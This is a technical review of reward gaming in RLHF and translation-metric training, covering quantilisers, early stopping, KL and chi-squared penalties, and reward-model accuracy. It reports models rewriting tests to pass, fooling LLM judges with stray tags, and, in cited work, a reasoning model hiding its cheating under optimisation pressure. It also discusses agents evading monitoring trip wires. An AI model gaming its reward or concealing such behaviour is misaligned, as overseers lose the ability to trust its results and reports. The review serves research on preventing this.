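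The proposal for adversarial reward functions resembles the later Adv-RM and ARA but relies more on human labeling. A second model would pick out suspicious high-scoring translations, bilingual readers would label them, and developers would refit the reward model on the labels. According to the 2016 paper, the checking model must be more powerful than the one it checks. This is hard to arrange when developers are training their strongest generator.

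A trip wire is a vulnerability that developers plant on purpose and monitor. They could add a small reward bonus for a rare phrase that good translations almost never need, then stop training if the phrase became more common. But reward training tends to amplify any phrase with a bonus as long as the generator sometimes writes it, so most runs would probably trigger the trip wire eventually. How soon they triggered it would be more useful to know, since real flaws of similar size and frequency should spread at a similar rate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that a capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while exploiting a less obvious vulnerability.

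Developers can also monitor training without planting anything, by comparing an agent's choices with those of a trusted, less optimised agent. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that do this. They measured how often a detector gave a bad agent a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one, where 50% is chance. The best results were about 89%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. For text, the trusted agent could be an earlier version of the generator that people had checked. However, such a detector could also flag a much better translator, because it measures only difference from the trusted one.

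### Choosing at random from the best outputs

Quantilisation limits how strongly a system can favour any one output. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation whose *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of reasonably safe actions, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. For text, the starting model could supply the base distribution and a learned metric the ranking.

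Suppose the starting model writes 1,000 translations. One is gamed and has no value, but the metric gives it the highest score. The quality of the other 999 is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the metric ranks them correctly.

| Selection | Chance of the gamed translation | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 1,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| Random choice from the top 100 | 1% | 94 |
| Random choice from the top 10 | 10% | 90 |
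| Highest score | 100% | 0 |

Picking from the 100 top-scoring translations gives most of the metric's benefit with little risk. Picking from fewer gives worse results, because the gamed translation is more likely to be picked and the higher quality of the remaining good translations doesn't make up for it.

The guarantee follows from the same counting. A quantiliser can make any output at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution $\gamma$. If $c(y)\ge 0$ is the harm done by output $y$, then

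$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c(y)]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c(y)]$$

Sampling at random from the top 10% of the starting model's texts, as ranked by the metric, limits the expected harm to at most 10 times that of the starting model. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. These limits hold no matter how much the metric overrates a text. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, a large enough error can multiply the odds of gamed text by thousands or millions.

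The guarantee depends on a good base distribution, because a tenfold increase in harm is tolerable only if the harm was small to begin with. If the starting model wrote gamed text 5% of the time and the metric ranked all of it first, half of the top 100 translations out of 1,000 would be gamed. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the limits multiply over successive rounds. If developers trained a generator to imitate the top 10% of its own outputs and did this three times, a bad output could become up to 1,000 times as common.

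A participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter said that how to train a quantiliser at all is an open problem. For text generation, developers can instead sample 100 outputs for each input and return a random one of the top ten. This is simple and needs no training, but it takes a lot of compute. It keeps the same limit, so an output becomes at most 10 times as likely as before. Best-of-N has a similar limit of N times.

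### Stopping early

Early stopping is the most common way to limit optimisation, and it needs no new theory. In one of the Atari experiments by Pan and colleagues, the proxy and the true reward at first improved together, but further training raised the proxy and lowered the true reward. Ideally, developers would stop training when the true reward peaks.

Developers can't use the proxy score to find the point where output quality peaks, because the score keeps rising past it. They could instead save a copy of the generator every few hundred steps, ask people to compare each copy's outputs with the starting model's, and keep the best copy. People would then make the final choice from a small set of copies, rather than leaving it to the reward model. If quality suddenly collapses between two evaluations, some computing time is wasted, but the earlier copies are still available.

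Stopping training after a fixed number of steps is easier but a poor substitute, because training exploits some flaws much sooner than others, as experiments with biases planted in LLM judges showed. Stopping also ends any useful learning still under way. Unlike quantilisation, it doesn't limit how much more likely an individual output can become, so one bad phrase could become hundreds of times more common while most of the text hardly changes.

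### Penalties and inoculation

Developers who know how a generator games its reward can target that behavior directly. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues compared several ways to do this on the Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to rewrite its tests. All of them reduced gaming to below 20%, but their effects on honest performance differed widely.

| Intervention | Share of puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|
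| Strict warning in the prompt | Fell to zero |
| Milder warning in the prompt | About 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for gaming | Recovered and kept rising |
| Removing gamed examples before training | About 78% |

The penalty $p$ reduces the reward for a gamed pass from 1 to $1-p$, while an honest solution still earns 1 and a failure earns 0. Even with $p=0.75$, gaming earns 0.25, more than a failure does. If a model can always game the test and can honestly solve a share $s$ of the puzzles, honest attempts earn more on average only when $s>1-p$. The model would therefore have to solve more than 75% of the puzzles with a penalty of 0.25, but only more than 25% with a penalty of 0.75. This may explain why larger penalties worked better.

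The benefit extended to HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, where the share of passing solutions that gamed the visible tests fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% with the largest one. However, penalties could instead teach models to hide their gaming. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a reasoning model first cheated openly and then, under more optimisation pressure, continued to cheat but hid its intentions.

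Inoculation prompting, proposed by Wichers and colleagues (2025), gives the model permission to cheat during training. In this experiment, the training prompt described the loophole and said that using it would pass the test. The model should then learn to game the test when the prompt mentions the loophole, but not otherwise. Gaming rose to nearly 100% during training and almost disappeared once the researchers removed the added text from the prompt. Honest performance was weak, which is understandable because a model that games nearly every puzzle gets little practice at solving them.

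All these results come from code tasks in which a program can check the truth, and Khalifa, Khan and colleagues state that their experiment doesn't cover reward models for natural language. Rewriting a test is also closer to reward tampering than to reward gaming. It leaves a changed file, which a simple comparison detects every time, but that check would miss a translation model that fills its sentences with ellipses, because only the translation changes.

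To make a penalty work on prose, developers would need a detector that recognises gamed text more reliably than the reward model does and keeps working while the generator trains against it. Inoculation prompting would require them to state the scorer's flaw before training, for example that it overrates ellipses. They might instead use a general instruction to write whatever scores well, but the Countdown-Code experiments tested only a specific loophole.

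Removing gamed examples beforehand looks the easiest to transfer, because readers would have to check each text only once and the generator couldn't adapt to their judgements. In a set the size of this one, they would need to find about 190 bad texts among 15,600. Missing a few might matter, because in tests with 5% to 20% gamed examples, smaller models still started gaming at 5%, though generally later than at higher shares. Filtering also can't prevent gaming that emerges during reward training without any examples, as happened in two of the eight models and in the translation models that learned to overuse ellipses.

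## Does a KL penalty prevent gaming or only slow it?

Many developers limit optimisation by adding a KL penalty, but researchers disagree about what this achieves. Some think the penalty keeps gaming limited because the generator's texts stay similar to the rated ones, on which the reward model is reliable. Others think the reward model's errors remain and the penalty only affects how quickly training reaches them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward model without correcting the model.

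Longer training should show which view is right. If the penalty only slows gaming, a penalised generator will eventually become as bad as an unpenalised one, whereas if it prevents gaming, the generator will settle at a point where people still prefer its text to the starting model's.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a generator moves away from its starting model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a generator of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy,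 by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$ for the square root of the divergence, the gold score $R$ followed a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

The starting model scores zero. The $\alpha$ terms describe the gain from optimisation, and the $\beta$ terms describe the loss from over-optimisation. All four are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty coefficient, which is also written $\beta$.

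For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

As divergence grows, the gold score rises and then falls for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. With invented values of $\alpha_{\text{bon}}=1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}}=0.2$, for example, the best-of-N gold score peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. According to the formulas, the gold score returns to the starting model's level at four times the peak's divergence for best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs much more divergence for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

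Better reward models raised the curve. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, and training on more comparisons generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The generator's size mattered less, and generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their runs and varied it in one series. A larger penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, an effect they compare to early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, widening its gap with the gold score.

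This result doesn't fully support either view. With larger coefficients the divergence stopped growing, so the penalty determined where training ended as well as how fast it went. But training still ended on the same curve, so the penalty avoided over-optimisation only if it stopped the generator before the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Even their runs without a penalty were somewhat restrained, because PPO limits the size of each update.

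### What a gold model can and cannot show

A gold model can score thousands of outputs consistently, which makes it possible to locate a peak. But its score is the true reward by definition, so the experiment can't reveal the gold model's own mistakes. The table shows some of the answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" that best-of-N chose using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

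| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado is a clear case of over-optimisation. But the gold model scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge, so the experiment counts this mistake as an improvement. A generator can also game a gold model directly. *Correlated Proxies* did not train a language model on its gold reward because it had found that enough optimisation could exploit that reward.

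Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting does not capture any gap between the labels and what people want. They add that reward models resemble one another, so a proxy may agree more with a gold model than with people. The curves are therefore good evidence that over-optimisation follows a regular pattern, but weaker evidence of where quality would peak for human readers.

Later experiments found similar patterns with other models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the results but did not remove over-optimisation.

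*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proposes a different formula. Performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted divergence. As $K$ increases, performance levels off instead of falling. The formula also implies that the useful divergence grows very slowly with the amount of data. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 11.5, which raises the maximum performance by only 12%.

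Ono and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, which was too weak to prevent gaming. The gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then fell, even though the penalty applied throughout. The proxy's accuracy on the new summaries dropped towards 50%, which is chance. Their own method, SignCert-PO, changes how training weights each output. Its final gold score was higher than that run's peak, so reweighting can reach gold scores that stopping the run early can't.

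### When rare errors are very large

A small KL divergence is reassuring only if it limits how much the reward can change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it doesn't when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

Suppose the starting model writes texts overrated by more than $t$ points with probability $1/t^3$, and a modified generator writes them with probability $10/t$ but otherwise behaves the same. If these texts are no better than average, true quality doesn't rise.

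| Overrated by more than | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 in a million | 10% | At least 10 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 points | 1 in a billion | 1% | At least 10 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 points | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | At least 10 | 0.02 |

As $t$ grows, the gain stays the same while the divergence shrinks towards zero, because the generator has to produce the overrated text less often. If errors above $t$ had a probability of $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats however large $t$ was.

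Kwa and colleagues also proved that the optimal generator's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

They tested two open reward models to see which case applies. Scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme errors may exist. Ordinary training would probably struggle to find them too, because a text with a starting probability of one in a billion is unlikely to turn up in a training run. Developers can also rule out the problem in the table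 by capping the reward, as some forms of reward reshaping do.

Light-tailed errors should not cause the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves if they are independent of quality, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on quality. In their example, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right for texts with quality below −1 or above 1 but erratic for those in between, although its average error is zero at every level of quality. The highest scores come from large overestimates of mediocre texts, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to zero. The theorem on heavy tails shows that a KL penalty gives no general guarantee, but dependence between error and quality seems the more likely problem in practice.

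### A penalty based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* studies what a developer can guarantee when the proxy is known to be good on the starting model's outputs. It calls a proxy $r$-correlated if its scores have a correlation of $r$ with the true reward on those outputs. It defines reward hacking as the case where optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward below the starting model's.

The guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence instead of KL:

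$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so chi-squared penalises rare text far more. Suppose training raises the share of gamed text to 10%. If the share started at one in a thousand, KL is 0.37 and chi-squared is 9.8. If it started at one in a million, KL is only 1.06, but chi-squared is about 10,000. In the last row of the heavy-tail example, KL is 0.02 and chi-squared is about a million.

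Let $\Delta J$ be the increase in average reward over the starting model and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward among the starting model's outputs. Then

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the right-hand side is positive, true quality must have improved. This bound is useful but strict. For a proxy with $r=0.6$ and normally distributed scores, it guarantees an improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations for best-of-4, but no improvement by best-of-8. Developers would also need enough human ratings of the starting model's outputs to estimate $r$.

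The experiments compared the penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model as the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs, so the difference between the penalties is too small to mean much. The chi-squared results varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the penalty worked over a wider range of coefficients.

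The gap between 9.16 and 16.81 is much stronger evidence that a suitable penalty can prevent a collapse. But the gain over the starting model was small, and the researchers used the gold reward to choose each coefficient. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also proposes a chi-squared penalty for a method resembling DPO, but *Correlated Proxies* describes that work as primarily theoretical.

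### Staying near the rated texts

Closeness to the starting model is only a stand-in for staying in the region where the reward model is reliable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to measure that region directly. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in the rated answers. During training, any token that this prediction rules out gets the lowest possible value, and the ordinary reward determines the values of the other tokens.

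The BSPO paper first tested whether unsupported tokens are a useful warning sign. When comparing new answers with the starting model's, the proxy agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time if the new answers had no unsupported tokens, and 58.10% if they did. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising at divergences where it had already begun to fall in runs with a KL penalty.

Ono and colleagues only partly reproduced the results when they ran BSPO themselves. It beat ordinary training for two smaller summarisation models but did worse for two larger ones, where its win rates were 50.0% and 63.1%, against 63.6% and 89.9% for ordinary training.

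Dai and colleagues assume that the reward model is accurate on familiar text, but some errors occur there too. The ellipses in the Chinese-English experiment appeared in the rated translations, so BSPO might have treated them as safe. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also tries to loosen the restriction. It acknowledges that token-level KL penalties reduce gaming significantly, but instead proposes limiting how far the outputs drift in a compressed representation of the text.

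### Avoiding narrow peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, don't limit the distance from the starting model at all. They argue that gamed text often lies on a narrow peak, where the score depends on some exact detail such as odd formatting. True quality should change more gradually. Their method therefore penalises the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the reward changes when the generator changes a little:

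$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

To estimate the effect of this penalty, the method computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again.

The table compares results for Qwen2.5 models, in percent. For general instructions, it shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the output to a reference answer. For mathematics, it shows the share of correct answers when the reward came from either fixed rules or an LLM judge that had the right answer.

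| Training | Instructions, 3B | Maths with rules, 0.5B | Maths with judge, 0.5B | Maths with judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 26.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 44.2 | 52.1 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 44.2 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty kept the larger model trained with the judge from collapsing. Without a penalty, models learned to fool judges by adding extra brackets and HTML tags, which the starting model presumably seldom wrote. With the more reliable rule-based reward, the KL penalty mostly held the small model back. This fits the recent practice of dropping the penalty for rule-based rewards.

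The instruction results also cast some doubt on the idea that a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early according to its win rate during training, and the penalty still added 8.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. If the two were equivalent, the penalty should have added little to a run with a well-chosen stopping point. However, tuning the coefficient gave the penalised method more attempts at a good result, so selection may explain part of the gain.

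Another of their experiments suggests that how training reaches the optimum also matters. They periodically replaced the starting model in the KL penalty with the current generator. In theory, $i$ such rounds have the same optimum as a single run with the coefficient divided by $i$, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. But for a summarisation model with 1 billion parameters, the resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed coefficient they tried did as well. Three of the four models improved, and the fourth stayed about the same.

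Ackermann and colleagues warn that the gradient penalty may favour a broad but wrong peak, and their proof assumes continuous outputs, whereas text is discrete. The penalty might not have stopped the spread of ellipses in the Chinese-English experiment, because the reward model overrated them in every context.

### The conditions that matter

A KL penalty can stop gaming as well as slow it, because it can keep the generator from moving any further. Whether the generator stops in time depends first on the kind of error. The penalty works best against text that the starting model almost never writes, as long as the reward doesn't overrate that text enormously. It is weaker against faults the starting model already has. Repetition in the output of translation models trained on BLEURT persisted under stronger penalties. WALAR's translator, which already chose the wrong language at times, collapsed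 when quality estimation was the only reward, despite a KL coefficient of 0.01.

For most of the successful penalties described here, the size was chosen using the same gold model or LLM judge that measured the final results. A developer with only the proxy can see that the divergence has stopped growing, but not whether it stopped before output quality began to fall. Human comparisons of saved versions of the model therefore remain useful even with a penalty.

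None of these experiments used human ratings to compare penalties at the same divergence, and most did not involve translation. To settle the question for natural text, researchers could train one translation model on one learned metric with several coefficients, including zero, and repeat each run with different random seeds. They would save versions of the model at fixed divergences, such as 5, 20, 50 and 100 nats. Professional translators would then compare each version's translations with the starting model's, without knowing which model produced which.

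If the ratings at a given divergence were the same for every coefficient, the penalty would amount to early stopping. If the penalised models were rated higher at the same divergence, the penalty would also be steering training towards better text. The researchers would then need to keep training the penalised models long after their divergence had levelled off and collect ratings again. Ratings that stayed above the starting model's would show that the penalty prevents gaming in that setting, while a continued decline would show that the penalty only delays gaming. The raters should see separate samples of long sentences and other uncommon cases, because a good average could hide the kind of repetition found with BLEURT.

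## Does closer agreement with human ratings make a metric safer to train on?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its agreement with people on a fixed set of rated texts. They usually measure agreement by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the text people preferred higher. Gaming still occurred in the first Sudoku experiment and in RIVAL's first training run, despite accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5%, even though a more accurate reward model has fewer mistakes to exploit and so should need less restraint from a KL penalty.

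Suppose a metric ranks translations correctly except for one in 1,000, which is bad but gets the top score. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such a translation, so the metric still ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly. For a metric with a more typical accuracy of 80%, the same flaw would lower accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Chance alone typically moves the result of a 2,000-pair test by about 0.9 points, so the test would not reveal the flaw.

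Best-of-N picks a bad output whenever at least one appears among the samples, which happens with probability $1-0.999^N$.

| Samples | Chance of picking a bad output |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

A second metric might misorder a quarter of all pairs, but only pairs of nearly equal quality. Although its accuracy would be only 75%, the output it scored highest out of 1,000 would be nearly as good as the best one. Accuracy doesn't reflect how serious a metric's mistakes are or whether optimisation will exploit them.

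### Low error and high regret

Regret is the true reward lost by optimising a learned reward instead of the true one. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low training error does not guarantee low regret. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a generator that writes one output for one input.

Let $D(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ in the rated data, $r$ the learned reward and $r^*$ the true reward, which runs from 0 to 1. The average error is

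$$\varepsilon=\sum_y D(y)\,|r(y)-r^*(y)|$$

If the generator always writes the output $\hat y$ with the highest learned reward, and $y^*$ is the best output, then

$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(\hat y)\;\le\;|r(y^*)-r^*(y^*)|+|r(\hat y)-r^*(\hat y)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{D_{\min}}$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest output in the data. The first step holds because $\hat y$ has at least as high a learned reward as $y^*$. The second holds because each error counts towards $\varepsilon$ with a weight of at least $D_{\min}$.

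A low enough error therefore guarantees low regret if the data cover every possible output. But if the rarest output has a probability of 0.001, the average error must be below 0.0001 to guarantee a regret below 0.1. A sentence has so many possible translations that most have a probability close to zero, which makes the guarantee useless. For any fixed error above zero, a worthless output can be so rare in the data that the reward model can rank it first without exceeding that error, and the regret is then 1, the highest possible.

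This argument depends on the generator maximising the learned reward exactly and on the errors occurring where they do the most harm. Real training usually stops before reaching that maximum, and many errors are harmless. Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when training penalises departure from the starting model. Their result concerns the policy that optimisation produces, whereas the unhackability theorem covers any change of policy. Experiments are needed to determine how often accurate reward models lead to poor generators in practice.

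### Accuracy and the trained generator

The table shows how closely the accuracy of reward models was correlated with the result of optimisation in four studies, which judged that result in different ways. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in one data set, and used each in turn as the true reward for the others. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected votes from real users. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used standard tests of mathematics, programming and other skills. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, used a high-quality reward model as the true reward.

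| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 10 | PPO, no KL penalty | 0.64 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Policy gradient, one pass through the data | −0.28 |

The highest correlation comes from mild optimisation. A flaw that appears in one of every 1,000 outputs would turn up in a best-of-16 sample only 1.6% of the time, so a metric can do well in this test and still be unsafe under longer training. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

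When Malik and colleagues trained a generator by PPO on 17 reward models, accuracy was much less informative. It helped identify the weakest reward models, but among those well matched to the generator, models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good generators. The researchers reported the best version saved during each run, so their results would not show any decline after the peak.

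The votes collected by Frick and colleagues are the most direct evidence of what people want. Each reward model scored 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers turned the scores into preference pairs for training Llama with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. The nine trained models' ratings ranged from 1,172 to 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original. Four were slightly below the original, but within the margin of error.

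All nine reward models had done well on RewardBench, the older benchmark used to test Crome, but among them, higher RewardBench scores went with worse generators. Accuracy on new human preferences was the best predictor of generator quality, and the correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used each reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. Frick and colleagues suggest that a generator can exploit weakness in any one domain. However, with only nine models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures, so the best ones may have come out ahead partly by chance.

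They also tested how well each reward model ranked 20 existing language models by overall quality. This ability barely correlated with the results of training. Translation research often judges metrics by how well they rank whole systems, which may not show which metrics are good to train on.

Wen, Lou and colleagues measured the share of the possible quality gain that a generator achieved when trained on a proxy reward. If training on the true reward would raise quality from 2 to 6 and training on the proxy raises it to 5, the share is 75%. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different shares, and they also differed in how badly generators over-optimised them. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, likewise found that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance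 of optimised generators. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this discrepancy the "proxy gap" and notes that most benchmarks still evaluate reward models in isolation.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The negative correlation in the table has an explanation that doesn't involve gaming. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by reward variance, which is the variance of the scores for a given prompt among the outputs that the generator is likely to write.

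Suppose a generator writes three translations equally often.

| Translation | Scores from model A | Scores from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 0.48 | 0.5 |

Model A orders all three pairs correctly, while model B ranks the bad translation above the mediocre one. But the good translation scores only 0.02 above the average under model A, compared with 0.4 under model B, and model B's reward variance is 400 times as high. A basic policy gradient therefore pushes up the good translation's probability 20 times as strongly with model B.

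Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $\text{variance}^{-1/3}$, which in this example is a factor of about 7. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. This second proof assumes that each output has its own adjustable parameter, which isn't true of language models.

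They then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the generator's own outputs and outputs by other models. A sixth ranked outputs exactly as the true reward did, so it was 100% accurate, but its scores were closer together. After normalising the overall scale of the scores, they found that this perfect ranker improved the generator much more slowly than reward models with about 60% to 66% accuracy on the generator's outputs. At first, training on some of the flawed models even worked better than training on the true reward.

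After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the perfect ranker was included. Razin and colleagues point out that other sets of reward models can show a different relationship.

A metric that makes a generator learn faster isn't necessarily safer to train on. When training on a flawed reward model continued for longer, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of gaming. Generators trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward with less KL divergence. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest rise in true reward. Low variance therefore explains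 why an accurate metric may be slow to improve a generator, but it isn't a reason to prefer an inaccurate metric for a long training run.

### When accuracy does help

Accuracy is a better guide when the test resembles the intended use. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the scores matters. Accuracy on the generator's own outputs and on prompts like those used in training should also be a better predictor of training results than accuracy on unrelated text.

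A reward model's accuracy can be misleading if it is measured on the wrong outputs. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on the generator's own outputs and another only on other models' outputs. The first was 66.0% accurate on the generator's outputs and 63.0% accurate on other models' outputs, while the second was 58.7% and 76.2% accurate. A benchmark made from other models' outputs would therefore favour the second by 13 points, yet reward models of the second kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause gaming.

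Malik and colleagues found a similar effect with PPO. Performance dropped when the reward model came from a different line of models than the generator, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. For this reason, some of the highest-scoring reward models on their benchmark hardly helped the generator. They recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a good reward model to their own base model and data, instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

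Wen, Lou and colleagues got a less clear result. When the test used outputs from the generator itself, the rank correlation between accuracy and training results rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. Their reward models differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong, rather than in the kinds of text they were trained on. This may be why the source of the test outputs mattered less.

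Matching the prompts helped in Wen, Lou and colleagues' best-of-N experiments. Results in mathematics correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but at only 0.29 with accuracy on chat. With PPO, the correlation was just 0.15 even for accuracy on mathematics. They suggest that different types of prompts affect one another during PPO training.

Together, these studies support using accuracy to reject poor reward models. They don't show that a reward model with 80% accuracy is safer to train on than one with 75%, particularly if accuracy was measured on another model's outputs.

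### How well translation metrics agree with people

The annual WMT conference on machine translation compares metrics on new translations that people have rated. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how closely metrics agreed with human ratings for 16 language pairs, both in ranking whole systems and in ranking different translations of the same source. The table gives average agreement, where 1 is perfect, for the 14 pairs that had reference translations.

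| Metric | What it compares with the translation | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | Reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 with reference | Source and reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET | Source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
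| Sentinel-cand | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | Source | 0.526 | 0.484 |

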